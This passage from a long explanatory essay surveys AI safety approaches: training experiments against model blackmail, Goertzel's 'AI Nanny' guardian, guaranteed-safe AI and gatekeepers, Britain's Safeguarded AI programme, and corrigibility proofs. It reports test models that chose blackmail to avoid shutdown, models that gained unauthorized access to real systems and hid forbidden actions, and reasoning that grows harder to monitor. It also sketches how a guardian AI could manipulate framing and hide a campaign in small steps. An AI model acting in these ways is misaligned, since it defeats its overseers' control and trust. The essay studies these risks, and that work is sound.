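| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though in them a person faces the difficult choice and the AI only talks to that person. They also did best on a separate, broader assessment of behaviour. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

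In other experiments, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results bear on the dispute about self-protection. In one transcript, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that it can't serve them once the company shuts it down, so it decides on blackmail. Muehlhauser expected this kind of reasoning, and here it arose without competition among AIs. But the team suspects that the model took the scene for the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. After the advice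 training, a model in the same situation considered blackmail, rejected it and accepted the shutdown. So, at least in these tests, teaching can override self-protection in a current model, as Goertzel would have hoped.

The study also shows that a company can wrongly conclude it has fixed a model's misbehavior if it trains the model on scenarios much like its tests. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

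Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This is compatible with the May results, where most of the obvious training data also generalized poorly and the good sets took many attempts to find, but it suggests that success is not yet routine.

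Giving a model the reasons behind its rules may not always help, either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examined several models trained on written rules. None showed extreme misalignment on a standard set of questions, but the researchers flagged 40.5% of answers as subtly misaligned when the rules came with the values behind them, and 32.5% when the rules stood alone. The figure for gpt-oss-20b, the comparison model, was 1.0%. Some of the flagged answers were only politically sensitive, so the percentages probably overstate the problem.

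Models have also misbehaved outside fictional tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real computer systems. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Goertzel expects early systems to fail and counts on people to learn from the failures, as companies do seem to be doing. But these failures also show that testing before release misses some dangerous behaviour.

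### Who decides what comes next

A developer who relies on tests can still decline to release a model that fails them. But companies run many of these tests on their own models, and they have commercial reasons to release them. Goertzel wanted humanity to choose the next step collectively, based on a theory, and nothing like that happens now. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in protest in 2026. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough".

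### Systems more capable than their testers

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and that estimate applies only to situations like those tested. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and that their methods can't yet rule out cases in which the model would choose to do something catastrophic.

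More capable models may be harder to test. Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

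The experimental approach also depends on people surviving its failures. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests was fictional, and the company had time to find a cause and improve the next model. Kutasov and colleagues write that failures of this kind would not yet be catastrophic at current capability levels, but that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. Developers might get only one try at aligning a system that could stop them from correcting it.

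To predict how such a system would behave, researchers would need a theory of why training works and when it stops working. Kutasov and colleagues have hypotheses, but they don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do, or exactly what a story must contain to improve a model's behaviour. Goertzel's plan called for a solid theory before anyone decided whether to build a superhuman AI, but the companies have made much more progress on building AI than on the theory.

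## The case for a temporary AI guardian

Goertzel doubted that progress in other technology would pause until there was a solid theory of AGI. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a temporary guardian, the AI Nanny, to gain time. It would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to bring about a good "singularity", the rapid rise to far superhuman intelligence that would follow if AIs kept designing better AIs. The name comes from the nanny who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

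Goertzel came to the idea reluctantly. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and he compared the Nanny to government, which he found offensive but necessary. Stone Age people could do without government because they were few and had few dangerous tools. Technology later made government both necessary and possible, and he thought it was now doing the same for the Nanny.

### The design

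The Nanny would be about as far above people as people are above apes. Goertzel called this only mildly superhuman, because he thought much greater intelligence was possible. The Nanny would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical. It would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Its programmers would give it seven:

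1. A strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
2. A strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence rapidly.
3. A duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A duty to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
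6. A strong inhibition against any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
7. A duty to keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel offered this as a rough sketch of a class of systems. The two inhibitions on self-modification are meant to keep the Nanny as its builders made it, and he accepted that they would also keep it from becoming much more intelligent. The inhibitions help only if the builders can write goals that capture what they intend, which critics doubt.

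The guardian's goal of ending disease and scarcity weakens Goertzel's own earlier objection to delay, because people could have many of an AGI's cures while they waited.

Goertzel also presented the idea to philosophers. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that human-level AI will lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. He expected this within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources. A defeater could also be "motivational", meaning that people or AIs lose interest in building more intelligent successors or decide not to. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), Goertzel presented the Nanny as a plausible motivational defeater. People would build an AI a little above the human level to stop anyone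 from building one far above it.

The paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on Chalmers's article. In the issue's *Introduction*, guest editor Awret (2012) wrote that Goertzel wanted to constrain AI both internally and externally. The Nanny would be constrained by its own goals and would itself constrain every other AI.

### The five premises

Goertzel's argument has four empirical premises and one value judgement.

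| Premise | Type | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| People can't in practice halt the exponential advance of technology | Empirical | They could stop before the most dangerous technologies arrive |
| Individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources | Empirical | Governments would only have to watch a few powerful organizations |
| People will be less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters | Empirical | Human inspectors could do the Nanny's job |
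| A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity | Empirical | Researchers might as well work on the better AI directly |
| A permanent or very long limit on new technologies is undesirable | Value judgement | A permanent Nanny, or a permanent ban, would do as well |

The argument for a temporary guardian is that technology will keep advancing and put more destructive power into more hands, while people lose track of who is doing what. Preventing a catastrophe will then take a guardian more capable than people. A Friendly AI could do the job, but an AI Nanny is easier to build. Because permanent limits are undesirable, the Nanny should have an end date.

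Goertzel thought each of the four empirical premises was likely but not certain. If they were independent and each 80% likely, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. They are not independent, since rapid technological progress would make several of them more likely, but the argument is still less certain than any one of its premises.

He illustrated the danger by imagining a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining up with terrorists, and asking what they could do now and what they could do in twenty years. Suppose that ten groups could cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The total risk over 200 years is about 2%. If cheaper technology raises the number of groups to 1,000, the risk is about 86%. A Nanny with a one in five chance of going disastrously wrong would be a good bet if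 there were 1,000 such groups, but reckless if there were only ten.

The premises don't include an estimate of how likely a Nanny is to go wrong. Under these premises, a Nanny is easier to build than the alternative, but it might still be too hard. Goertzel acknowledged that a Nanny would be risky but said the question was whether it was better than the alternatives.

### The alternatives he rejected

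The computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Bill McKibben thought technology had gone far enough and wanted people to give up much of its further development. Goertzel replied that they had no practical plan. He wrote that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", in which people give up only selected dangerous technologies. He admitted that the hardest part was deciding how finely to draw the lines, but thought people could manage it. Goertzel doubted this, because a selective ban becomes harder to enforce as dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to use. He thought enforcement would require some form of Nanny.

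He expected no more from government regulators, whom he called slow and unsophisticated. A more hopeful 2007 talk, published by the IEET, which also published Goertzel's essays, called on governments and security companies to develop detectors for machine minds and countermeasures against them, building on the networks that already respond to computer viruses. People would do the monitoring, with better tools. One reader of Goertzel's proposal commented that anyone who controlled so many robots could do a lot of good with only mildly intelligent software. A later variant, *Narrow AI Nanny*, would use narrow AI to run the surveillance.

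Goertzel would have welcomed a Friendly AI, but he wrote that nobody had any idea how to make one. He thought it would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while human-level AI would take a series of moderate ones with ordinary engineering in between. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis proposed accepting that AI would replace humanity, and even welcoming it. Goertzel pointed out that human extinction might leave no worthy successors, because an accident could destroy all life and intelligence on Earth.

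Bess (2020) lends some support to Goertzel's doubts about restraint. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess argues that people should not build human-level machines until someone can show that they are stable and obedient. But such machines would give their makers immense power, and Bess thinks history gives little reason to count on restraint. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is more optimistic. It describes superintelligence as "far from inevitable" and argues that people can have useful AI tools without it.

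Goertzel's premise is broader than his argument requires. It may be possible to halt one part of technology even if it is impossible to halt technology in general. In his example, one country gives up three fields at once while its rivals carry on, which is about the hardest case for relinquishment. An agreement among the major powers that covered only AGI would require them to give up much less. It would also be easier to enforce while training the most capable models requires large data centres, though that could change as methods improve.

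### A laboratory begins a dangerous project

Suppose the Nanny has been running for thirty years when a private laboratory sets out to build an AI that can improve itself rapidly. The laboratory's staff hope to cure the remaining diseases, and they tell outsiders they are doing drug research.

The Nanny has to detect dangerous projects. A laboratory running one buys chips, uses more electricity and hires specialists, but so do many harmless laboratories. If there are a million research projects in the world and 100 of them are dangerous, a monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 99 will be real. To identify those 99, the Nanny has to understand the research itself, so it needs general intelligence as well as surveillance.

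The Nanny then has to judge the project against its goals. A rapidly improving AI could take control away from the Nanny, so the Nanny has a duty to prevent it. The same duty covers some less frightening inventions, such as encryption that would hide people from the Nanny's surveillance. But the Nanny also has a duty to help end disease, and within 200 years it must give way to a more intelligent AI, which somebody has to develop and test. The commenter jimrandomh pointed out this last conflict under Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about the proposal. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, suggested that the Nanny would probably block only unauthorized or unsupervised work. Research would then need a licence, which this laboratory does not have.

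Next, the Nanny has to predict how many people would oppose each possible response. Suppose it expects 10% to oppose warning the director, 40% to oppose cutting off the laboratory's electricity, and 85% to oppose sending robots to destroy the machines and detain the staff. It would then have a strong inhibition against the raid. Goertzel did not say how much danger would override that inhibition, so it's unclear what the Nanny should do if only a raid would work.

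The prediction also depends on how the Nanny describes the raid. People might oppose a raid on a laboratory that is looking for a cancer cure but support one that stops an AI from killing everyone, even if both descriptions fit the same raid. As jimrandomh argued, people's objections depend more on how an action is presented than on the action itself, and the Nanny could manipulate the presentation. Some actions would be too complicated for people to understand, and people might come to trust the Nanny so much that they objected to nothing.

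The Nanny could also divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking steps. To ruin a laboratory, it might delay a shipment of chips, raise the price of electricity and find the best researchers better jobs elsewhere. Few people would object to any one of these steps, but many might object to the secret campaign as a whole. The rule also gives little protection to minorities, including the laboratory's staff.

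Finally, the Nanny turns off the power through the building's automatic systems and stops self-driving trucks from delivering more chips. The director protests that the AI was only a tool for finding drugs and that the Nanny has misread the AI's goals. The Nanny must consider this if the director is intelligent and thoughtful, but a clever liar would make the same argument. In jimrandomh's view, this openness looked like a security hole, and it might work only if the Nanny took suggestions from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers. Goertzel's sketch doesn't mention a court or anyone else who could overrule the Nanny.

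### Whether anyone could build and install it

Goertzel answered the objection that AGI is too hard by arguing that an effort like the Manhattan Project could produce a Nanny in a couple of decades. He cited a survey from a 2009 AGI conference in which a sizeable share of researchers thought human-level AGI was possible within a few decades. His own forecast in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of that name, was one to two decades. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the objection is now much weaker.

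Turning an AGI into a Nanny may be the harder part. Goertzel thought this would not be much of a problem for systems with explicit goals, such as his OpenCog, and he expected the first AGI to be of this type. He conceded that it might be a more serious problem for an AGI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers only weakly understood how it represented things. Today's most capable models do not copy the brain, but their developers also understand them only in part, so by his reasoning they would be difficult to turn into a Nanny.

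Some people told him that the surveillance would be too hard. He replied that surveillance technology was advancing quickly for other reasons, and cited David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* for the view that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Collecting the data is probably the easier part, and an AGI could help make sense of it, but the main difficulty is getting access to secretive organizations. One reader of the essay doubted that military and intelligence agencies would ever be open, even under a world government. Those agencies have the money and secrecy to run the sort of project that a Nanny should stop.

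Goertzel agreed that installing a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He thought both were conceivable, and that leaders would cooperate more readily once the dangers were obvious.

This answer is hard to reconcile with his case against relinquishment. He rejected relinquishment because rival states would not all stop, yet the cooperative route requires the same states to give up control to a machine. Obvious dangers would also make it easier to agree on a ban. He could reply that states have to agree to a Nanny only once, while a ban has to hold every year as the technology becomes cheaper. That is an advantage, but governments may also find an irreversible decision harder to accept than a treaty they can leave. If one party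 acted alone instead, everyone else would see it as an attempt to take over the world and might try to stop it by force.

Another objection was that someone might invent a technology smarter than the Nanny without the Nanny noticing. Goertzel responded by comparing the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison is persuasive once the Nanny is running and has surveillance everywhere.

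Chalmers was more worried about the period before that. In his reply to the commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, he wrote that a Nanny must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it is ready, somebody will probably have a more intelligent AI without a Nanny's goals. Suppose that ordinary projects reach a new level of intelligence every two years, and that turning an AGI into a Nanny takes three years. An AI one level higher will then exist a year before the Nanny does. The Nanny also can't catch up quickly, because it is inhibited from rapidly increasing its intelligence.

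Chalmers thought a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this problem, but he was not sure such coordination was feasible. He warned that if a single group broke away before the Nanny was complete, the outcome could be worse than if nobody had tried to build one. Even so, he thought the idea deserved serious consideration. Another commenter on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov, feared the proposal was so vague that many AGI projects could adopt the label without changing what they did.

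People also asked Goertzel how anyone could trust the builders not to include a secret override that made the Nanny obey only them. He answered that if others suspected an override, they might capture and torture the builders to get the password. This is a weak deterrent, because builders who controlled the Nanny could use it to protect themselves. His better answer was to make the project open, international and democratic. This fits his 2015 criticism of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose ideas he considered elitist because they suggested that a small group might best develop advanced AI in secret. But an open project would show rivals how to build an AGI as intelligent as the Nanny, which makes Chalmers's problem worse.

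One complaint was that somebody might discover a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control, too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel answered only "Oops." Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that people should get a feel for how a Nanny works before giving it much power. This could reveal some flaws, but it would be difficult to test how a Nanny behaves with control of the world before giving it that control.

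### After 200 years

Goertzel's choice of 200 years was arbitrary. He did not know what would follow them, and said that this was the point. After that much protected research, people would have a much better idea of what was possible. If they still didn't know how to bring about a good singularity, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for handing over control.

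Goertzel's answers don't quite fit the design. The Nanny must hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, even if no one has found a safe one by then. It also has a strong inhibition against changing its goals, including this deadline, so people might not be able to extend its term. When someone asked what would happen if researchers succeeded after only 20 years, Goertzel agreed that everyone would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience. But he wrote the goal as "within 200 years", which would allow an early handover.

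The 2012 paper distinguishes a Nanny that would delay the singularity until humanity better understands how to bring it about in a positive way from one that would prevent it forever. LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry, lists three options for when the Nanny's rule would end: on a fixed date, once a set of conditions is met, or never. A date is easy to check but may come too early or too late. A condition such as "people understand enough" avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when it is met, and the Nanny's own judgement on this would determine how long it stayed in power.

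A permanent Nanny would never have to allow research on its own replacement, so it would avoid the conflict jimrandomh found between blocking dangerous AI and preparing a successor. But any mistake in its goals would also be permanent, and keeping it forever contradicts Goertzel's premise that very long limits on technology are undesirable. Someone who thinks no singularity is worth the risk might still prefer a permanent Nanny.

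A temporary Nanny might become permanent anyway. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on the LessWrong post, compared it to Britain's income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and which Parliament still renews each year when it expires. Goertzel's Nanny would have a duty to leave, so its term would be harder to extend by habit. But after 200 years without disease or scarcity, no one alive would remember life without it, and many people might want to launch it again.

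## The case for proving less about more limited systems

Goertzel's guardian would need good judgement about almost everything people do. Some computer scientists would require much less of a machine. They share MIRI's interest in proof, but they would use it to show that a system with one job, such as balancing an electricity grid, will not cause any of a short list of harms. The AI inside can be as hard to understand as today's models, and nobody has to prove anything about its goals.

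*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of methods its name, "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade. They want AI developers to give a similar failure rate for their systems and defend the assumptions behind it.

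### The three parts of the design

The design starts with a world model, which predicts what would happen after each action the AI might take. The model expresses some uncertainty as probabilities. Where nobody knows the odds, it gives a range of possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

The specification then defines which outcomes are acceptable, often by setting an upper limit on the probability of some harm. It can refer only to things the world model describes.

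Finally, a verifier shows that the AI's action, or its whole control program, meets the specification in the world model. It records the argument in a certificate that a simple program can check. Finding the argument may take a very capable AI, but nobody has to trust that AI, because the checker will reject any faulty argument.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give.

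| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | None, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges rely on their intuitions | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
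| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proven limit on the chance of failure, short enough for people to read |

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would need something close to the most ambitious specification, but handwritten rules could be enough for a grid controller. The verifier can't be weakened as much, because Dalrymple and colleagues say only the top three of their eleven verifier levels give strong guarantees.

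Proponents prefer proofs that use a separate world model to direct proofs about the AI's own reasoning, because the world model may be much simpler than that reasoning. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated.

### A battery on a small grid

Suppose an AI controls a large battery on an island. It can charge the battery when electricity is cheap, but charging adds to demand, and the grid blacks out if demand exceeds supply. The world model for the next hour makes three assumptions:

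- The island's generators supply 120 megawatts (MW), or 100 MW if the largest one fails.
- The chance that the largest one fails is at most 1 in 10,000.
- Demand without the battery is between 91 and 95 MW. There is a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that it goes higher, up to 100 MW, and this is independent of any generator failure.

The specification can follow a proposal by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, to limit the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Here the limit is one in a million per hour:

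$$P(\text{blackout if the AI acts, but none if it does nothing}) \le 10^{-6}.$$

A gatekeeper stands between the AI and the battery and passes only actions with a valid certificate.

| Proposed action | What would have to happen for it to cause a blackout | Added probability, at most | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge at 10 MW | The generator fails | 1 in 10,000 | Blocks it |
| Charge at 5 MW | The generator fails and demand is above 95 MW | 1 in 10 million | Allows it |
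| Do nothing | – | 0 | Allows it |

If the generator fails, supply drops to 100 MW. Charging at 10 MW takes demand to at least 101 MW, so every failure causes a blackout. Charging at 5 MW takes normal demand to 100 MW at most, which the grid can still meet. A failure then causes a blackout only if demand is also unusually high. The two events are independent, so the probability of both is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$. The certificate lists these steps, and the checker repeats the arithmetic. Charging at 10 MW every hour for a year could bring the chance of a blackout to 58%, while the limit keeps it below 1%.

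A real grid has far too many possible states to list this way, so the certificate might instead be a mathematical function that measures how close the grid is to danger, and a proof that its value never rises. An AI can learn such a function by training, and checking the function is much easier than finding it.

The world model may be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares it with what actually happens. If demand reached 104 MW, one of the assumptions would be false, and a simpler backup controller would take over. Switching everything off is often unsafe. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway still needs someone or something to steer it.

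They also work out how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Yudkowsky's argument about repeated self-modification uses the same formula. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is about 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This helps if people use the interval to correct the model.

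### Proof as a defence against a stronger AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro asked what could protect people from a hostile AI that is more intelligent than humans. Such an AI might talk people into anything, and it might find flaws that no tester had thought of. But it can't prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof takes very little intelligence. A 300-line program can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

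Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. A program comes with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to physical machines, using tamper-resistant hardware that operates only when given a valid proof. In their example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The data centre's chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

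Goertzel's Nanny would have to find a secret laboratory, whereas under this plan the laboratory's own chips would block the dangerous program. But every maker of powerful chips would have to adopt the same standard, and chips already in use have no such checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect neural networks to be too messy to verify. They would use the networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then have AI translate the results into ordinary code that carries a proof. This is the most speculative part of the plan, because it assumes that what a large network has learned can be expressed in code that a verifier can check.

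Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they argue that if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI might find it. This is correct about proofs that exist in principle, but a system can be safe even if nobody has found the proof or the proof is too long to write down. The argument is a strong reason to want proofs when an opponent is searching for flaws, but it doesn't show that a system without a known proof will fail.

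Attackers have also broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. They list as an unsolved problem how to prove that such sensors would detect every possible attack.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024 the British government has funded an attempt to put these ideas into practice through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for ARIA, suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA then put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple.

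Dalrymple wanted to show that a gatekeeper could work in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids, and that an AI behind it could outperform existing methods. One part of the programme would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results. He hoped to answer people who thought that nobody could specify safety in the real world, that certified AI could not compete, or that nobody would use it.

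He also had a political aim. In his simplified model of governments' choices, it would be rational for them to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed that research on gatekeepers could make powerful AI safe within 15 years, and that AI behind gatekeepers would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

By April 2025, nine teams across Britain were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, at the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

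In November 2025, ARIA halted the machine-learning part just before applications for its main award closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the verification tools.

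ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as grids, though existing projects could finish. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make dangerous, highly capable AI openly available. They did make it available, and a gatekeeper can't restrain an AI that people use without one.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, rewrote the programme's plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

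Software suits proof better than a grid does, because an attacker on a network can only send it data, and engineers can describe its responses exactly. To keep the problem this well defined, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt suppliers or measure a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA estimates that attacks needing neither trickery nor a corrupted supplier account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even for software, the call combines proof with testing. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and verify software for six weeks, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it.

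The change of course is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work, because ARIA did not build and test one on a large physical system. It cancelled the machine-learning work partly because AI had progressed faster than expected, which helps the technical side of the plan. But nobody in the programme has yet shown that a certified controller can outperform an ordinary one on a real grid, and with the funding round gone, they may never try. The political side has fared worse, since the programme's director no longer counts on an agreement.

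The evidence is stronger for software. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break. The vehicles it was built for included a helicopter able to carry a crew.

### Proving that an agent accepts correction

A proof can also cover how an agent treats the people in charge of it. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let those people correct, modify or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

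1. The agent shuts down when people ask it to.
2. It does not stop people from using the off switch.
3. It does not press the switch itself or get others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it does its job.

Nayebi argues that if some environments let an agent tamper with its reward, no single reward can make it meet all five requirements in every environment. He therefore gives the agent five separate scores, which are, in order of importance, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

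In the simplest version, the agent makes one choice. It can disable the off switch and act at once, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or shut itself down. Suppose waiting earns 100 points for deference and acting at once loses 100. Suppose also that acting could gain the agent at most 120 points for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. Those gains total 190, less than the 200-point difference in deference, so the agent waits however tempting the task is, because the task score has a fixed maximum.

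An agent that waits for permission can still do harm if people approve the wrong things. Nayebi proves that people benefit on average if two assumptions hold. The first, vigilance, is that the person switches the agent off whenever its proposal looks worse than a shutdown, given what the person has seen. The second, caution, is that shutting the agent down at the start would do no harm on average. An engineer supervising a battery controller might be this vigilant for a day, but would find it hard to keep up for years.

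An agent would also have to learn its five scores from data, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi shows that small errors cause only a small chance of failure in a single step. But the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, and tests measure errors only in the situations somebody tries.

The theorem for many steps is much weaker. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than

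$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

Here $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are the weights on the five scores, $B$ is the largest possible task score, and $\gamma$ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. One of the margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$. Nayebi's other conditions make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. Both can be true only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1, which means the agent hardly plans ahead. The limit on the chance of failure then grows more than tenfold with every step. If it is one in a million for one step, it is above 100% by the seventh, so it no longer guarantees anything.

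The fourth requirement holds because every new agent inherits the same five scores. If an attacker rewrites the scores, no method can determine for every altered agent whether it will stay safe forever. However, Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is practical.

### An AI that predicts and does not act

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. It would form theories to explain its observations, judge how likely each is, and answer questions by combining their predictions. It could also act as a gatekeeper by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

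Suppose the Scientist AI considers two theories of the island's grid. In the first, demand and generator failures are independent, as the world model assumed. In the second, the generator fails only on very hot days, when demand is also high, so charging at 5 MW carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the Scientist AI gives the second theory a probability of 30%, it calculates an overall risk of about 1 in 33,000 and blocks charging at 5 MW, which the first gatekeeper allowed.

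The predictor is cautious in this way only if the second theory is among those it considers. Its answer is also an estimate, not a proven limit, though the estimate should improve with more computing power. Someone would still have to show that a very capable predictor does not acquire goals during training.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could only hope that AI would soon find difficult proofs by itself. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ammann recalls this in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and adds that AI is now starting to apply the same ability to real software.

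AI has also greatly reduced the work needed to verify software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took more than 20 person-years. In a 2025 test with 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs and proved them correct in 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. SoTA Letters describes a larger case from 2026 involving zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite it in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

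The old objection that proofs take too much work is therefore much weaker, at least for precisely stated problems. Writing the statement is now the harder part. Olympiad problems come with exact statements, but nobody has an equally exact and accepted statement of what a safe power grid is, let alone a safe AGI. Even zlib's theorem leaves something out, because a program that never made a file smaller would also satisfy it.

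The world model doesn't become more accurate either. An AI might prove in seconds that charging the island's battery at 5 MW meets the limit, but the proof would still assume that generator failures and high demand are independent. If hot weather causes both, the true risk could be a thousand times the proven figure.

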